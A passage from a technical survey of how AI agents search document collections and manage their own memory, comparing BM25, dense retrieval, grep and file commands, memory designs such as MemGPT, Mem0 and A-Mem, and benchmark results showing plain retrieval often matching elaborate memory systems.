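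The paper's retrieval figures need similar care. Pi-Serini counts a document as "surfaced" if it appears anywhere in a stored ranking of 1,000, which is 1% of the whole collection. With GPT-5.5, the searches surfaced 94.7% of the evidence documents by that measure, far more than the 79.0% for GPT-5 with the dense retriever, but the model saw excerpts from only 73.6% of the evidence documents. Storing a longer ranking had little effect on what the model saw. With GPT-5.4, going from 5 stored documents to 1,000 raised the surfaced share from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share with excerpts shown to the model never rose above 74.7%. None of the models used the browsing tool more than once per question on average.

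### Grep against vector search

Grep is much simpler than BM25. It is a standard command that finds text matching an exact string or pattern, and it needs no index. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared it with vector search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. They ran each model in their own harness, Chronos, and in the command-line agent made by the model's developer. The search results went either straight into the context window or into a file that the model had to open or search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

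| Model and harness | Grep, shown directly | Grep, in a file | Vector, shown directly | Vector, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 83.6 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
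| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

Grep scored higher in all ten comparisons when the results appeared directly, but in only five when they went into a file. Changing the harness mattered about as much as changing the search method. Opus 4.6 with grep, for example, scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. Writing the results to a file caused the largest drop, from 93.1% to 55.2% for GPT-5.4 with grep in Codex. The search was the same, so the model must have had trouble opening the file and using its contents.

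Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because the answers tend to be exact dates, counts and names from the chats. The histories are also short enough to scan in full, at 39 to 66 sessions per question.

The Chronos results don't isolate the effect of grep, because Chronos gave the agent the top 15 results of a vector search before its first call, even in the grep condition. Its preprocessing had also extracted dates and events from the chats into a separate searchable record. Grep's wins in the command-line agents are better evidence, but a second experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the ordering. When the same questions were tested again with the full histories, Opus 4.6 in Chronos did better with vector search (92.2%) than with grep (89.7%). Haiku 4.5 with grep in Claude Code scored 81.9%, compared with 55.2% in the first experiment. Scores changed so much between two runs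 of nominally the same setup that small differences in the table mean little, and even the larger ones need to be replicated.

### Working on the files directly

The agents in the grep study had little besides a search tool. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) instead gives agents ordinary file commands and no search engine, an approach it calls direct corpus interaction. For example, an agent can search for a name with grep, pass the matches to a second command that keeps only those mentioning 2024, and read the lines around one match. Nobody has to build an index, so the agent can use new or edited files immediately.

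On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% this way in Claude Code, at a cost of $1,016, and 69.0% with the dense retriever, at a cost of $1,440. The two runs also used different harnesses, so some of the gain may come from Claude Code. Li and colleagues also report gains of about 30 points on sets of Wikipedia questions, but they compared Sonnet 4.6 with search agents of 7 to 32 billion weights, so the difference is probably due more to the models than to the tools.

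The file commands helped by letting the agent search inside a promising document for a date or a name and follow that up, whereas the dense retriever gave it only an excerpt. They did not help by finding more of the relevant documents. Sonnet 4.6 with file commands correctly answered 176 questions that it missed with the dense retriever. For 142 of these, the retriever had returned at least one document containing the answer, and for 59 it had returned all such documents. GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model, also answered far more questions correctly with file commands than with dense retrieval, even though it reached an average of only 28% of the answer documents per question, compared with 57%.

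Grep and a file reader alone provided most of the benefit of a full set of commands. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 45% with dense retrieval, 61% with only grep and a file reader, and 73% with unrestricted commands. The restricted version made about as many calls as the dense one and cost less, while the unrestricted version needed nearly twice as many calls.

An, Jung and colleagues repeated this comparison in October 2026 in *Let Agents Design How They Search*, with the same model and dense retriever but on 800 questions.

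| Tools given to GPT-5.4 nano | Li and colleagues, 100 questions | An and colleagues, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | 32 | 47.5 |
| Dense search | 45 | 62.6 |
| File commands | 73 | 71.6 |

File commands scored about the same in both studies, but both search tools did much better in the later one, so the lead of file commands over dense search fell from 28 points to 9. Since 100 questions is a small sample, chance could explain part of the change, but probably not all of it. The result depends heavily on how carefully researchers set up the conventional search tool, as it did with BM25 in Pi-Serini.

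### Why repeated searching can make up for a weak retriever

Unlike a system that searches once, an agent can try again when the retriever misses the right document. If each query had a 30% chance of finding the document, independently of the others, five queries would find it 83% of the time and ten queries 97%.

Real queries are not independent. If a document only says "automobile", ten queries for "car" will all fail under word matching. The agent needs to try different words, which can be synonyms the model learned in training or new names from the results it reads, such as Mack Rides in the roller-coaster example. BM25 and grep are very good at finding such names. By searching again with different words, the model does some of the semantic matching that a dense retriever would otherwise do.

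This works better with stronger models. In Chen and colleagues' original comparison, which gave every model the same basic tool, moving from dense retrieval to BM25 lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 21 points and GPT-5's by about 14. GPT-4.1 made about 10 BM25 searches per question, while GPT-5 made 23.

The number of searches matters less than what the agent does after a failed one. In Pi-Serini, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 32 searches per question and scored 54.8%, while GPT-5.5 made 13.5 and scored 83.1%. Hsu and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 69.8%. Both models sometimes guessed an answer and searched for it by name. When the guess didn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the question, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same wrong candidate. In Hsu and colleagues' example, an agent looking for a small ramen shop near Tokyo station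 with a red lantern outside might try a famous chain first, and must then abandon it when it finds nothing about a lantern.

### When a prepared index is worth having

Dense retrieval still has an advantage when the agent can't guess the wording of the document. BRIGHT is a benchmark of difficult questions whose relevant documents often share few words with them. An and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano on four BRIGHT subjects and scored how near the top of its list it placed the relevant documents, on a scale from 0 to 100. File commands scored 45.7, dense search 45.0 and BM25 39.0. File commands had led dense search by 9 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but here they led by only 0.7 points, and on economics questions dense search led 34.6 to 31.3.

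Large collections are a bigger problem for file commands. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to BrowseComp-Plus and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the number of tool calls per question from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent reached its tool-call limit on 20 of the questions. A pattern that matches a dozen lines in a small collection may match thousands in a large one, and grep doesn't rank them.

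An index can also save time, since grep scans the text again with every call, but whether it does depends on the search method. When An and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on BRIGHT, the tools took 0.4 seconds per question with BM25, 23.1 seconds with file commands and 33.2 seconds with dense search. Dense search has to run every query through an embedding model, whose speed depends on its size and the hardware.

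A designer can combine the two approaches by using an index to find candidate documents and file commands to examine them. An and colleagues tested one such system, DR-DCI, which lets the agent copy dense search results into an empty folder and work on them there. On BrowseComp-Plus, DR-DCI scored 73.1% with GPT-5.4 nano, slightly more than file commands alone. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it scored 69.6%, compared with 60.9% for file commands alone. On BRIGHT, however, it did worse than file commands with both models.

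### How much text a search should return

Every search result stays in the context window for the rest of the task. The original BrowseComp-Plus tool can add up to 2,560 tokens per search, or about 59,000 tokens over the 23 searches that GPT-5 made with BM25. Shorter results would leave more room, but short chunks are harder to find because they lack context. For example, the sentence "He founded it two years later" matches almost no useful query.

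*CORE* (Vuong, Pham et al., 2026) separates the text that the system searches from the text that it returns. A dense retriever first finds 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens. A multi-vector model then reranks them and keeps ten, normally from ten different documents. The system divides each of these passages into about 20 overlapping segments of roughly 100 tokens and returns only the segment that best matches the query. It can find that segment by reusing the reranker's scores, which already compare every query token with every passage token. Ten results then take up about 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

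A short segment can leave out something the agent needs, so CORE has a second tool that goes back to a document from an earlier search. The agent names the document and describes what to look for, and the tool returns the best-matching passage along with the one before it. If a later search finds a segment the agent has already seen, the harness replaces the text with a short reference. Vuong and colleagues compared CORE with two other research harnesses using three models and three benchmarks, one with 553 million documents. CORE had the highest accuracy in every combination of model and benchmark.

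The best tools depend on the collection. An and colleagues built SearchWeaver, a system that has a model design them. It starts with plain file commands. Claude Opus 5.5 reads records of the agent's searches, including its failures, and writes new tools, instructions and supporting files. After ten rounds, the system keeps the version that did best on practice questions. For BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers used 30 practice questions and tested the result on 800 others, which avoids the overlap between tuning and test questions in Pi-Serini.

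The winning design for BrowseComp-Plus included an index of document titles, a search that combined BM25 with dense retrieval, and a tool for checking a candidate against each clue in the question. It raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy from 71.6% to 78.4%. Much of the gain came from better instructions, since a version of the method that could change only the instructions reached 75.6%. The tools also raised Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 60.9% to 73.9%, although they weren't designed for that model. But the method needs practice questions with known answers, and the designs may need updating when the documents change.

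### Searching for the tools themselves

An agent connected to many services faces the same problem with its tools. The harness usually puts every tool's description into the context window at the start. This works for ten tools, but Sen and colleagues cite a research collection of more than 16,000. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions would take up 1.6 million tokens, more than the million-token windows of current Claude models.

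The harness can instead index the tool descriptions and give the model one tool that searches them. If asked to move a meeting, the agent might search for "change calendar event", receive five descriptions and call the tool that fits. With 500 tools and 100 tokens per description, it would read 500 tokens of descriptions instead of 50,000, plus the short description of the search tool. Claude Code's skills save space in a similar way.

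Searching for tools saves space in the context window, but it adds a step and can miss the right tool. If a tool's description says "reschedule appointment" and the search matches only words, an agent that searches with different words may conclude that no suitable tool exists. Developers can reduce this risk by writing descriptions using words that users are likely to choose, and by keeping the few tools that nearly every task needs permanently in the context window.

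## How does an agent write and manage its own memory?

The agents in the previous sections searched encyclopedia articles, web pages and files that people had written. When an agent keeps its own records, the model or its harness has to decide which events to keep, how to phrase them, when to revise an entry and whether to delete it, and these decisions limit what later searches can find.

Memory designs differ most visibly when a fact changes. Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that she lives in New York, and in June that she has moved to San Francisco. The assistant needs the new city to find her a dentist, and the old one if she asks about a restaurant in her old neighbourhood.

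### Generative Agents: keep everything and rank it

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes a simulated small town with 25 characters, all run by ChatGPT. Each character has a "memory stream", a list of short sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". The software adds everything the character perceives and deletes nothing. It also records when each memory was created and last retrieved.

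The stream soon outgrows the context window, so the software scores every memory against the current situation:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues give recency, importance and relevance a weight of 1 each. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved, so it falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.30 after ten days. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. The software then rescales each measure so that the lowest-scoring memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

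Here is how three memories might rank for the query "Where does the user live?", with invented ratings:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has moved to San Francisco | 24 | 0.89 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.84 + 1 + 0.93 = 2.77 |
| The user lives in New York | 240 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.80 | 0 + 0.71 + 1 = 1.71 |
| The user had toast for breakfast | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

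The San Francisco memory ranks first partly by luck. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so an outdated memory keeps a high recency score as long as the agent keeps using it. If the agent had retrieved the New York memory an hour ago, that memory would score 2.71 and the San Francisco memory 1.93. Rescaling over only three memories exaggerates this change in scores. In a long stream, the two would score much closer together and both would probably enter the prompt, where the model would have to determine which one is current.

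Ranking memories also doesn't combine many small events into a conclusion. When asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, a version of the student Klaus with only raw observations chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues added a step called reflection. It runs when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens roughly two or three times a game day. The model reads the 100 latest memories and proposes three questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite the memories supporting them. The software adds these conclusions to the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

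A reflection can stay in the memory stream after its evidence is out of date. If the agent concluded in the spring that the user was settled in New York, that conclusion is still there after June, even if the user has since moved. The reflection cites the memories it was based on, but no mechanism removes it when they no longer support it.

### MemGPT: move text in and out of the window

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large disk. The context window is the small memory, and it contains fixed instructions, a block of notes with a size limit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, "recall storage" keeps every message, and "archival storage" holds longer text that the model saves. The model edits its notes and searches both stores by calling functions, and it can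 make several calls in a row before it replies.

When the window is about 70% full, the harness warns the model so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the harness replaces a batch of messages with a summary, and the removed messages remain searchable in recall storage. With the 8,192-token window of the original GPT-4, the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens, and removing half a window's worth of messages would free about 4,100.

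When the user mentions her move, the model should call the function that changes "New York" to "San Francisco" in its notes. The new city is then in the context window at every step, and a search of recall storage can still find the January message. If the model doesn't make that call, the notes will still list the wrong city, and the message that corrects them will eventually drop out of the window.

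Moving text out of the context window carries another risk, which Du calls "memory blindness". An agent that has archived a fact may have no sign in its window that the fact exists, and so no reason to search for it. MemGPT has since become Letta, a platform for building agents (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026).

### Mem0: from overwriting to adding

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores short facts instead of whole messages. After each exchange, a model reads the latest pair of messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts any facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system finds the ten most similar stored memories and asks the model to choose one of four operations. ADD stores the fact as a new entry, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

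The June conversation produces the fact "User has moved to San Francisco", and the search returns "User lives in New York". These conflict, so the model should delete the older entry, which leaves the store without the information needed to answer questions about the old neighbourhood. If the model treats the move as added detail, it might instead update the entry to "User moved from New York to San Francisco". The amount of history kept depends on one judgement by a small model (GPT-4o mini in the paper's experiments).

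Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as a graph, with people and places as points and relationships as labelled links between them. When a relationship ends, this version marks the link as invalid but keeps it, so the New York link would still be available for questions about the past.

In April 2026 the company behind Mem0 released a version that only adds memories, without overwriting or deleting old ones. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates had sometimes erased key details and that deletions had removed facts the system needed later. If a user moves to San Francisco, the new version stores the move next to the old address and relies on search to rank the current one higher. It also extracts and stores facts with one model call instead of two, which roughly halves the time. Because the number of entries keeps growing,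 Mem0 advises developers who have a hard limit to set expiry dates or clean up periodically.

Mem0's score on questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval, the chat-history benchmark from the grep study. But the company changed the search method at the same time and began storing facts stated by the agent as well as the user, so the gain can't be attributed to the add-only rule. Keeping both facts also means that the model reading them has to resolve the conflict. On a benchmark with histories of a million tokens, the new version scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest score among ten kinds of task.

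### A-Mem: let new notes revise old ones

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping one idea per index card and linking related cards. Each note contains the original text and a timestamp, and a model adds keywords, tags and a short description. The system computes one embedding from the text and these additions, so a search can match a note through words that the user never said.

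When a new note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and the model selects which ones to link to the new note. The model then processes each neighbour in turn and may rewrite its description, keywords and tags based on the new information. Xu and colleagues call this step "memory evolution".

For the move, the model would link the June note to the January one and could change the older note's description from "the user's home city" to "the user's home until June 2026". The January text stays the same. This handles the change better than deleting the note or leaving it unmarked, if the revision is correct. But the revised note replaces the old one, so a bad revision destroys the earlier description. If the model mistook a work trip for a move, it could relabel a correct address as out of date.

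All this means writing a memory takes a lot of computation. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls for every new memory, one to write the note and another to handle links and revisions. Reading needs no model call beyond the agent's own, because the system only compares embeddings.

### Notes in plain files

Several current products use simpler stores but still follow MemGPT's principle that an agent manages its own memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) also finds this principle in the memory files of modern coding agents.

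Claude Code saves four kinds of information: facts about the user, corrections and confirmed approaches, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. It skips anything it can work out from the code, including file paths and debugging fixes. The harness records when each note was written so the model can judge how current it is. If the index of notes grows past its size limit, the harness returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the next session won't load the excess. Users can read, edit and delete all these files, which makes a wrong note easier to find than a wrong entry in a database of embeddings.

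Anthropic's *Memory tool* offers similar storage to developers who build their own agents. The model can view, create, edit, rename and delete files. It requests these operations and the developer's software carries them out, so the developer can reject a request or remove sensitive data first. An instruction added automatically tells the model to check its memory before doing anything else and to assume its context could be reset at any moment.

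With this tool, one command can replace "New York" with "San Francisco". The record of the old city is lost unless the model writes a sentence that includes both cities. The command also changes only one place in one file, so a separate note about the user's favourite New York gym would stay the same.

For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In each later session, the agent should read both first and update the log before the session ends. It should tick off a feature only after testing it end to end, since it will rely on the checklist in the next session.

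According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the company's coding agent, Codex, waits until a session has been idle for some time, then extracts useful facts in the background and merges them into local files. Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, gives the default wait as six hours. The delay avoids summarising unfinished work, but lessons from one session won't be available to another that starts an hour later. OpenAI tells developers to put rules that must always apply in a project's instruction file and to treat memories only as a helpful addition. Developers can keep Codex from forming memories from sessions that used web search or outside tools, which reduces the chance of storing planted text.

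### Summaries when the context fills

A long task can fill the context window within a single session. Systems usually handle this through compaction, which replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic's interface does this automatically as the conversation approaches the limit. It can also clear only the results of selected tool calls, which suits material the agent can fetch again, such as a directory listing.

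A summary has to omit details before anyone knows which ones will matter. If the user mentions her move in passing during a long coding session, a summary of the code changes could easily leave it out. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear. Anthropic therefore recommends combining compaction with memory files, which store the information that must not be lost.

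Repeated summarising loses more detail. MemGPT makes each new summary from the previous summary and the messages it is about to remove, so a detail from the first hour must survive every later round. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail would have about a 59% chance of surviving five rounds.

Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about five earlier chat sessions. It answered 32.1% correctly from a summary and 92.5% when it could search the full history with MemGPT. The questions were about narrow details, which summaries are especially likely to drop, so the gap would probably be smaller for questions about the general course of a conversation. Keeping the original messages searchable is still a practical safeguard, since text takes up little disk space.

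### Consolidation between sessions

Notes that an agent writes mid-task are often hasty, and over many sessions they build up duplicates and contradictions. Some products now tidy them in a separate process. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes one such process, the "dreaming" introduced earlier, which was still a research preview in November 2026. Each job reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries with the latest values and adding patterns it found across sessions. A job takes from minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the total length of the transcripts.

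The job never changes the original store, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's process replaces old values, as the first version of Mem0 did, so after the user's move the new store would normally contain only San Francisco. The earlier store remains as a backup if the developer keeps it, but an agent that reads only the new store can't answer questions about the old neighbourhood.

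ChatGPT has used a background process, also called dreaming, since April 2025. Before that, it saved memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI found that these memories tended to go stale. A plan can become outdated without the user saying anything, because its date passes. Vaughan says the newer version changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Mem0's four operations would not have made this update, because they run only when a new message arrives.

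Consolidation can also reveal patterns that no single entry states. In an example from Mem0, eight Friday orders of pad thai suggest that the user likes Thai food. Reflection in Generative Agents was an early way to find such patterns.

### Checking for duplicates before saving

A simple check when the agent saves a memory can prevent some of this clutter. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave four GPT-5 models a six-turn conversation about planning a trip, in which the user stated five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian. The models saw only the last four messages and had tools for saving and recalling facts. At the end, the user asked them to list all five requirements.

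The models listed between 3.6 and 4.8 requirements on average. The store had lost nothing, but the models weren't shown what they had already saved, so they saved the same requirement up to four times in different words. Each run made a single search that returned eight entries, and duplicates took up places that could have gone to other requirements. Khan and Lipizzi then added a program that skipped a save if the new entry had a similarity of at least 0.70 to an existing one. The averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

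Models that had no store but repeated every requirement in each reply scored a perfect 5.0. Repetition is the simpler solution for five facts and six turns, but its cost grows with the conversation, and by 25 turns it cost more than the store with all four models.

None of the requirements changed during these conversations, so the experiment didn't test the harder case, where new information replaces old. "User lives in New York" and "User lives in San Francisco" share most of their words and could well score above 0.70. The program would then skip the new city but report the save to the model as successful. A similarity check can recognise a repeated subject, but distinguishing a repetition from a correction requires something more, such as Mem0's model call.

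### Training a model to manage memory

The systems described so far rely on prompts or fixed rules to decide what to save. Other methods, such as Memory-R1 and Mem-α, apply the reinforcement learning used for search to these decisions. *Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a memory manager for long tasks, and *Memex(RL)* (2026) trains agents to use an indexed memory of their experience.

The main difficulty is the delay between a decision and its effect. If an agent deletes the New York entry in June and the user first asks about her old neighbourhood in September, training has to use the reward for that answer to judge a deletion made many steps earlier. This resembles the problem of working out which search deserves credit for an answer, but with more steps in between. Fine-Mem and MemBuilder therefore use more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

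What a model learns also depends on its training questions. Suppose GRPO compares two attempts, one that deletes the old address and one that keeps both addresses. If the only question is where the user lives now, both attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about deletion. Adding a question about the previous city would favour keeping both. A penalty on the size of the store would instead favour deleting anything the model doesn't need to answer the training questions.

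### When memory is too slow to check

An agent also has to decide how often to read its memory, and a slow store can make frequent reading impractical. In a second experiment, Khan and Lipizzi gave GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini 24 security alerts over four turns, half of them reworded repeats. The models could see only the last four exchanges and had to decide whether to investigate each alert. Before each investigation, a program searched the store and blocked the investigation if the agent had already done it. The program had 100 milliseconds per turn for these searches. If the next search wouldn't fit in the remaining time, the investigation went ahead unchecked.

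Khan and Lipizzi then changed only the delay of each search. The table shows the number of repeated investigations, out of a possible 12, averaged over five sets of alerts.

| Added delay per search | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The store never returned a wrong answer. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, typical of a database in a distant data centre, no search finished within the limit, so the program made no checks. The models recognised about five of the repeats themselves and investigated the rest again.

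The result depends on the 100-millisecond limit. Six searches of 110 milliseconds take about two-thirds of a second, less than the second or so that a model needs for one step of reasoning, so a designer who accepted that wait could check every alert. Khan and Lipizzi express the trade-off as

f = β / (1 − β) · r / c,

where f is the number of searches an agent can afford per reasoning step, β is the share of total time allowed for memory, r is the time for one step and c is the time for one search. With β at 10% and steps of one second, a store in the same program as the agent allows about 950 searches per step if a small local model computes the embeddings. If the embeddings come from a service over the network, c rises to about 0.2 seconds and the agent can afford only 0.55 searches per step, however fast the store is. Khan develops the store used in these tests, so he has an interest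 in the case for fast local storage.

An agent can also read the store less often, by loading its contents into the context window once at the start of each turn. With this method, there were 0.6 repeated investigations with GPT-5 nano and 0.4 with GPT-5 mini, too close to zero for the experiment to distinguish from the results of checking at every step. The method can miss a repeat that arrives in the same turn as the original, so checking at every step matters most for agents that take many actions between messages.

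## Do elaborate memory systems beat plain retrieval?

A memory system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. A-Mem, for example, makes two model calls for every note it saves. The alternative is to keep the raw record. When a question arrives, the harness can either search the record in chunks, which is plain retrieval, or put the whole history into the context window. Several research groups compared these options in 2026, each using the same reader (the model that writes the answer) for every option. On questions about past conversations, plain retrieval usually matched or beat the memory systems and used far less computation. Memory systems did better on some tasks where the agent had to apply past information that the request didn't mention.

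### What the memory benchmarks test

*LongMemEval* (2024), the source of the chat histories in the grep study, has 500 questions. In the standard version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with its own history of about 50 chat sessions and 115,000 tokens, and only a few sessions contain the evidence. One question is "How much discount will I get on my next purchase at FreshMart?" In the history, the user mentions that 500 points gets her $5 off her next purchase, so the answer is $5. Other questions require combining several sessions, working out when something happened, using the latest version of a fact that changed, or reporting that the history doesn't contain the answer.

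LoCoMo is an older benchmark of ten long conversations between pairs of simulated characters. *AMA* (2026) puts the average conversation at about 16,600 tokens, which a current model can easily read in full. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers. The audit also found that a commonly used grading model accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers, so a lead of a few points on LoCoMo means little.

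*MINTEval* (2026) is harder because later entries in its histories interfere with earlier ones. The histories include software changes and successive versions of Wikipedia pages. A typical question is how many days a file existed before someone deleted it. PersonaMem-v2 has multiple-choice questions about preferences that a user revealed only in passing.

### Eleven memory systems against plain retrieval

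*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 memory systems on LongMemEval-S, PersonaMem-v2 and MINTEval with three reader models. Its version of plain retrieval cuts the history into chunks of about 1,000 characters, searches them with both BM25 and a dense retriever, and reranks the results. In a two-round version, the reader writes a second query if it judges the chunks insufficient.

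The table shows the percentage of questions that the strongest reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered correctly. It includes five of the memory systems, among them the best one on each benchmark.

| Method | LongMemEval-S | PersonaMem-v2 | MINTEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| Whole history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Plain retrieval, one round | 82.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
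| A-Mem | 84.0 | 41.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleMem | 84.0 | 45.1 | 22.9 |
| LightMem | 77.0 | 45.9 | 25.2 |
| PlugMem | 70.0 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Mem-T | 78.0 | 41.0 | 38.4 |

Two-round plain retrieval beat every memory system on LongMemEval-S and PersonaMem-v2. On MINTEval, PlugMem and Mem-T beat plain retrieval, but providing the whole history scored highest. Across all three reader models and all three benchmarks, a memory system outscored two-round retrieval in 9 of 99 comparisons, none of them on LongMemEval-S.

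The LongMemEval-S scores in the table come from only 100 questions, so each question is worth one percentage point. Much of plain retrieval's lead comes from its second round of searching. With only one round, it scored 82%, two points below A-Mem and SimpleMem. The best memory systems did about as well as a single search of the raw history, and adding a second search helped more than any of the work those systems did in advance.

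The elaborate memory systems also used much more computation. For the 100 LongMemEval-S questions, A-Mem processed about 175 million tokens in 98,400 model calls, while two-round retrieval processed 0.65 million tokens in 200 calls. LongMemEval puts A-Mem at a disadvantage because it has one question per history, so A-Mem uses each memory it builds for only one answer. On PersonaMem-v2, which has about 25 questions per history, A-Mem used about 15 times as many tokens as two-round retrieval, compared with about 270 times on LongMemEval-S.

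Poor settings probably don't explain the memory systems' results. He et al. let most of the systems return more memories than their defaults allow, which raised A-Mem's score with GPT-5.6 Luna from 73% to 84%. They also varied plain retrieval's chunking, embedding model and reranker, and most changes moved its score by only a few points.

### How writing a memory can lose or bury evidence

The FreshMart question shows how a memory system can lose a fact. Memory-R2, a system trained by reinforcement learning, recorded that the user was shopping at FreshMart more often because of a 500-point discount offer. It left out the $5, and the reader model answered $1. Plain retrieval found the user's original remark, and the reader model answered correctly.

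Rewriting a fact can also change its meaning. In another LongMemEval history, a user says on 24 January that her new laptop backpack arrived on 20 January. SimpleMem recorded that she started using it on 20 January. The note looks reasonable, but it omits the delivery date, which the reader needs to work out how long the delivery took.

He and colleagues measured how much information memory systems lose by having people compare 500 passages with the memories that each system made from them. Memory-R2 fully preserved 72.6% of the passages, PlugMem 79.6% and MemoryOS 98.4%. Yet MemoryOS scored below one-round plain retrieval on LongMemEval-S with all three reader models, so preserving the information isn't enough to beat plain retrieval.

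The search also has to find the relevant remark, and rewriting can make that harder. A system may split one remark into several memories, and the search may return only some of them. It may bury the remark in a long user profile, where unrelated details weaken the match with the question. It may also replace the words the remark shared with the question. With LightMem, the reader model did nearly as well when given the right memories as when given the original passages, but LightMem's search often missed those memories.

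Rewriting helps with other questions. On 25 May, one user said she had fixed a fence three weeks ago and trimmed her goats' hooves about two weeks ago. When asked which she did first, the reader with plain retrieval wrongly chose the hooves. The reader with SimpleMem, which had saved the fence repair with the date 4 May, answered correctly. PlugMem helped with a question about the average age of a user, her parents and her grandparents by collecting the five ages from three sessions into one note.

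The same feature can help with one question and hurt with another. One user saw goldfinches on a walk and mentioned them in a chat a week later. SimpleMem stored the birds and the walk as separate memories and gave the birds the date of the chat, which misled the reader.

Searching the raw history and the memories together reduces these losses. He and colleagues did this and reranked all the results as one list. On LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.6-27B as the reader, SimpleMem's score rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, Mem-T's from 75.0% to 80.0%, and MemoryOS's from 73.4% to 76.4%. Two-round plain retrieval scored 81.4% with the same reader. These results favour adding memories to the raw record over replacing it with them.

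### Why earlier comparisons favoured memory systems

Papers that introduce memory systems have often reported that their systems beat retrieval, or have not tested retrieval at all. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* that the comparison depends heavily on the search method. With MiniLM, a small, older embedding model, plain retrieval scored 63.2% on LongMemEval-S, slightly below LightMem, which uses the same model and scored 64.0%. With a newer embedding model, plain retrieval scored 78.0%.

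A better embedding model might help the memory systems as much as it helps plain retrieval. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the contents of six memory systems fixed and tested them with eight search methods and eight limits on the amount of retrieved text. Plain retrieval still performed best overall.

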